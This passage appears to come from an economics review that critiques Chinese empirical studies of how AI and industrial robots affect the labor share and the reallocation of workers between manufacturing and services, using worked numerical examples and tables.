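Hui (2022), in *人工智能与劳动收入份额* (AI and the labor share), prefers patents because they cover more of AI than robots do, including the data analysis at its core. But patents record inventions, and the inventor is often not the user. If a software company in Hangzhou patents a system that hospitals all over China adopt, the patent counts toward Hangzhou and the software industry. Other researchers compare places inside and outside the AI pilot zones, 17 cities and one county that the science ministry designated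 between 2019 and 2021 to promote AI. That comparison measures the effect of a policy, which may include subsidies and new buildings as well as AI. Li and Wang end their review of the field by asking for better measures of AI adoption.

### Do workers move toward services or manufacturing?

Zheng, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能如何影响劳动收入份额* (how AI affects the labor share), come closest to Guo's subject. They use data on Chinese cities and firms from 2010 to 2021 and find that AI raises the labor share in both. In cities, part of the increase comes from a more advanced industrial structure, which in Chinese research usually means that services have grown relative to manufacturing. This is consistent with a positive between-sector effect, but it does not establish that AI shifted activity between sectors by changing prices. Cities with more AI may also be getting richer, and richer households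 spend more on services. Zheng and colleagues base their study on the theory of biased technological progress, in which a new technology favors some inputs over others.

Two studies of robots also suggest that employment is shifting toward services. Dong, Pan and Chi (2022), in *工业机器人如何重塑中国就业结构？* (how do industrial robots reshape China's employment structure?), combine IFR robot counts with a national household survey. They attribute to robots 12.56 percent of the fall in manufacturing's employment share relative to services between 2013 and 2017. More new workers started in services, and people moved there from industries other than manufacturing, but the number of factory workers moving there did not rise significantly.

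Guo Han and Feng use 7,674 observations from another household survey between 2015 and 2019 and find that robot exposure makes people more likely to move into services. It also raises monthly pay, but people work fewer months and earn less over the year. Guo Han and Feng use months worked to represent labor's share of production, but this measure does not show how income is divided between labor and capital. Chinese economists also disagree on what Guo's 2019 paper found. Guo Han and Feng cite it for the view that the effect on workers' income and participation is uncertain, while Li, Yan and Pan cited it for a fall in the labor share.

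Chen Ying, Chen Ziqi and Gong (2025), in *人工智能如何驱动劳动力再配置？* (how does AI drive the reallocation of labor?), find that workers moved in the opposite direction. They compare how workers' moves changed in provinces with a pilot zone and in provinces without one. In 15,147 observations from 2016 to 2022, the zones made a worker 1.9 percentage points more likely to move from services to manufacturing, with a standard error of 0.5 points. Only 5.6 percent of the sample made such a move, so the effect is large.

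It is less clear that manufacturing gained workers overall. A larger group, 6.8 percent of the sample, moved from manufacturing to services. Chen and colleagues did not estimate the zones' effect on that group because the two sets of provinces already differed before the policy began. The zones may have increased movement in both directions. The survey also covers only people who already had jobs, so it misses the new entrants who mattered most in Dong, Pan and Chi's study.

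The geography is also coarse. Once one city becomes a pilot zone, Chen and colleagues count everyone in the province as affected, so they treat a shop assistant in rural Guangdong as exposed to Shenzhen's AI policy. They also contradict themselves about who moved. In the abstract, they report a stronger effect for producer services, which serve other businesses, but in their regressions the effect is 2.8 points for people from consumer services and a statistically insignificant 1.6 points for people from producer services.

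Chen and colleagues explain the move to manufacturing with a general equilibrium model. In simpler notation, its main condition is

growth of manufacturing jobs relative to consumer-service jobs = φ × [(eₘ − 1) × kₘ − (eₛ − 1) × kₛ]

where φ is the strength of AI's effect on workers' productivity, k is the growth of AI-related capital in each sector, and e is the elasticity of substitution between high-skilled and low-skilled workers. Let φ be 0.5 and AI capital grow by 10 percent in both sectors. If the elasticity is 1.5 in manufacturing and 1.2 in services, manufacturing jobs grow by 1.5 percent relative to service jobs. If the two elasticities trade places, manufacturing jobs shrink by 1.5 percent.

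Chen and colleagues assume that the elasticity is higher in manufacturing. They argue that capital replaces labor more easily there, but that is a different elasticity. Their condition also leaves out how readily buyers switch between goods and services, which is central to Guo's kind of model. They do not cite Guo's 2019 paper, although one of the two papers their model follows is by Guo's coauthor Pan Shan and others.

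### Could any result contradict the theory?

The simple price mechanism can move workers either way:

| | AI helps manufacturing more | AI helps services more |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between sectors below 1 | Workers move to services | Workers move to manufacturing |
| Elasticity between sectors above 1 | Workers move to manufacturing | Workers move to services |

Each direction of movement appears twice in the table, so a study that observes only which way workers move cannot contradict the theory. Zheng, Wang and Zhang's result fits the table if goods and services are poor substitutes and AI helps manufacturing more. Chen and colleagues' result fits if goods and services are again poor substitutes but the pilot zones mostly promoted AI that helps services. Neither study shows that these conditions held.

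Trade between provinces may be a simpler explanation. If AI makes factories in Guangdong cheaper to run, they can take orders away from factories in other provinces and hire more people, even if Chinese buyers purchase hardly any more goods overall. Restaurants and hospitals serve mostly local customers, so they have less room to expand this way. A comparison between provinces can therefore show workers moving into manufacturing while the same technology moves them out of it nationally. Building the zones could have a similar effect, since Chen and colleagues note that new computing centers and other AI infrastructure create jobs directly.

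The theory can still be refuted. If researchers established that goods and services are poor substitutes in China and that AI had raised productivity mostly in manufacturing, workers should move toward services. A national shift toward manufacturing would then count against the price mechanism. A defender could reply that demand for chips and servers had outweighed this mechanism, but investment data could check that reply. The theory is hard to test at present because researchers lack measured elasticities. As long as they can choose the elasticities after seeing the result, a shift in either direction is weak support.

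The between-sector effect may also be small. With the labor shares used earlier (0.50 in manufacturing and 0.60 in services), moving 1.9 percent of national output from services into manufacturing would lower the national labor share by only 0.19 percentage points. Changes within sectors and firms can easily be larger.

### The labor share in cities

Hui counted 21,118 Chinese patents related to machine learning or deep learning and compared them with the labor share in 287 cities from 2005 to 2018. The regressions control for fixed differences between cities and for events that affected all cities in a given year. A 10 percent increase in AI patents goes with a labor share about 0.6 percent higher, which would take a share of 50 percent to 50.3 percent. The corresponding figure is about 0.3 percent in manufacturing and 0.9 percent in services.

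The labor share equals the average wage divided by output per worker. Hui explains the result by arguing that AI raises wages before it raises productivity. Five years after the patents, productivity is higher and the effect on the labor share has disappeared. Hui compares the delayed gain to the Solow paradox, in which computers were slow to raise measured productivity.

The difference between sectors, which matters most for Guo's argument, is not stable. When Hui excludes Beijing, Shanghai and the other two cities with provincial status, the increase becomes 0.9 percent in manufacturing and 0.5 percent in services, which reverses the order. The patent measure also limits the sample. It has values for only 593 of roughly 4,000 combinations of city and year, probably because the logarithm of zero patents is undefined.

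The typical labor share in Hui's data is only about 12 percent, while Yi and Zhou report about half for China as a whole, so the figures probably leave out a large part of labor income. Hui tries to address reverse causation by using other counts of AI patents, but these have the same weakness as the original count because cities that pay well may attract the people who file patents. Hui does not cite Guo.

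### Why firm studies disagree

Studies of companies disagree most sharply about whether robots raise or lower the labor share. Yi and colleagues (2024), in *机器人应用、企业规模分化与劳动收入份额* (robots, diverging firm sizes and the labor share), find that imported robots lower the average labor share in Chinese industry. Robots also strengthen the tendency of larger firms to have lower labor shares, which pulls the total down further. For example, a small firm might pay workers 60 percent of its income and a large one 40 percent. If the large firm grows from half to 70 percent of their combined income, the total labor share falls from 50 to 46 percent, even though neither firm's labor share changes. But *Industrial Robots, Skill Structural Upgrading, and Enterprises' Labor Income Share* (2024), a study of listed Chinese manufacturers, reports that robots raise the labor share.

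Studies of AI also disagree. Zeng and Zhao (2025), in *人工智能发展对企业劳动收入份额的影响* (the effect of AI development on firms' labor share), find that pilot zones raised the labor share of listed nonfinancial companies and that ordinary employees benefited most. They attribute the increase to easier financing, more innovation and a more skilled workforce. He and Mao (2025), in *人工智能、企业市场势力与劳动收入份额* (AI, firms' market power and the labor share), find that companies with more AI patents have lower labor shares.

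| Study | Measure | Units and years | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | AI use | Cities and firms, 2010–2021 | Higher |
| Hui | AI patents | Cities, 2005–2018 | Higher, then no effect after five years |
| Zeng and Zhao | Pilot zones | Listed companies, 2016–2022 | Higher |
| He and Mao | AI patents | Listed companies, 2012–2022 | Lower |

Zeng and Zhao's result and He and Mao's can both be correct. For example, two companies in a pilot zone might each start with a labor share of 15 percent. If the zone brings in money and makes skilled staff harder to hire, the share might rise to 16 percent in the company without AI patents and to 15.5 percent in the company with them. Zeng and Zhao would compare both companies with others outside the zone and find an increase of 0.75 percentage points. He and Mao would compare the two companies with each other and find that AI lowers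 the share by 0.5 percentage points.

He and Mao used a language model to pick out AI patents, and their sample has 29,467 company-years. Their main estimate implies that when a company goes from no AI patents in a year to nine, its labor share falls by about 0.55 percentage points. The average labor share is only 14.6 percent because they divide payments to employees by revenue, which includes the cost of materials. If a company pays 15 in wages, 15 to capital and 70 for materials, its labor share by this measure is 15 percent. If its spending on materials rises to 80 and it passes the increase on to customers, the share falls to 13.6 percent, although workers still get half of the income the company generates.

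He and Mao also control for everything that affects a whole industry in a given year. This is sensible for comparing companies, but it excludes any movement of activity between industries. Their estimate can therefore provide some evidence about the within-sector effect but none about Guo's structural channel.

### Market power

The short accounts of Guo's paper do not mention market power, and models of this kind usually assume that competition leaves firms no excess profit. If Guo makes that assumption, the model leaves out the cause that He and Mao emphasize. In their model,

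labor share = Φ / (1 + μ)

where μ is the markup, the percentage by which price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit, and Φ depends on technology, wages and the cost of AI. If Φ is 0.60, a rise in the markup from 10 to 20 percent lowers the labor share from about 0.55 to 0.50. No elasticity between capital and labor has to change. He and Mao argue that AI raises markups by cutting costs and by making products harder to replace.

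He and Mao's evidence for this is modest. AI patents raise the estimated markup, but the effect is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. This increase, multiplied by the markup's effect on the labor share, accounts for about one-sixth of the share's total fall. The link between markups and the labor share may also result partly from the estimation method, because economists estimate markups of this type from the share of revenue that a company spends on an input. If that input is labor, a low labor share automatically produces a high markup. He and Mao do not specify which input they used.

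He and Mao also reject capital deepening, an increase in capital per worker, too quickly. They cite a 2023 paper on industrial robots by He, Zhu Guoyue and Feng Dawei for this channel and two others, changes in workforce skills and the replacement of workers by machines. In He and Mao's data, AI patents are associated with more capital per worker, which is associated with a lower labor share. The product of these two effects is about four-fifths as large as the corresponding product for market power. He and Mao dismiss the channel because AI has no significant effect once they control for capital, but that is what one would expect if AI affected the labor share through capital. The check uses only half the sample, so it is inconclusive, but it does not rule out the substitution between capital and labor that matters in models like Guo's. He and Mao do not cite Guo's paper.

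Market power would also affect the movement between sectors. Suppose AI lets manufacturers use 10 percent fewer inputs for each product, and the elasticity of substitution between goods and services is 0.5. If competition forces manufacturers to cut prices by the full 10 percent, their employment falls by about 5 percent relative to services. If they cut prices by only 5 percent and keep the rest as profit, customers buy fewer extra goods, and relative employment falls by about 8 percent. The smaller price cut therefore shifts less spending to services but moves more workers there.

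He and Mao's estimates also differ greatly between industries. The fall in the labor share is about four times as large in software and information services as in manufacturing, and about 60 times as large in finance. Their estimate for education implies that a single patent would cut the labor share by about 21 points, which is too large to be believable. But if AI does lower the labor share more in services than in manufacturing, the growth of services will raise the national share less than Guo's structural channel suggests.
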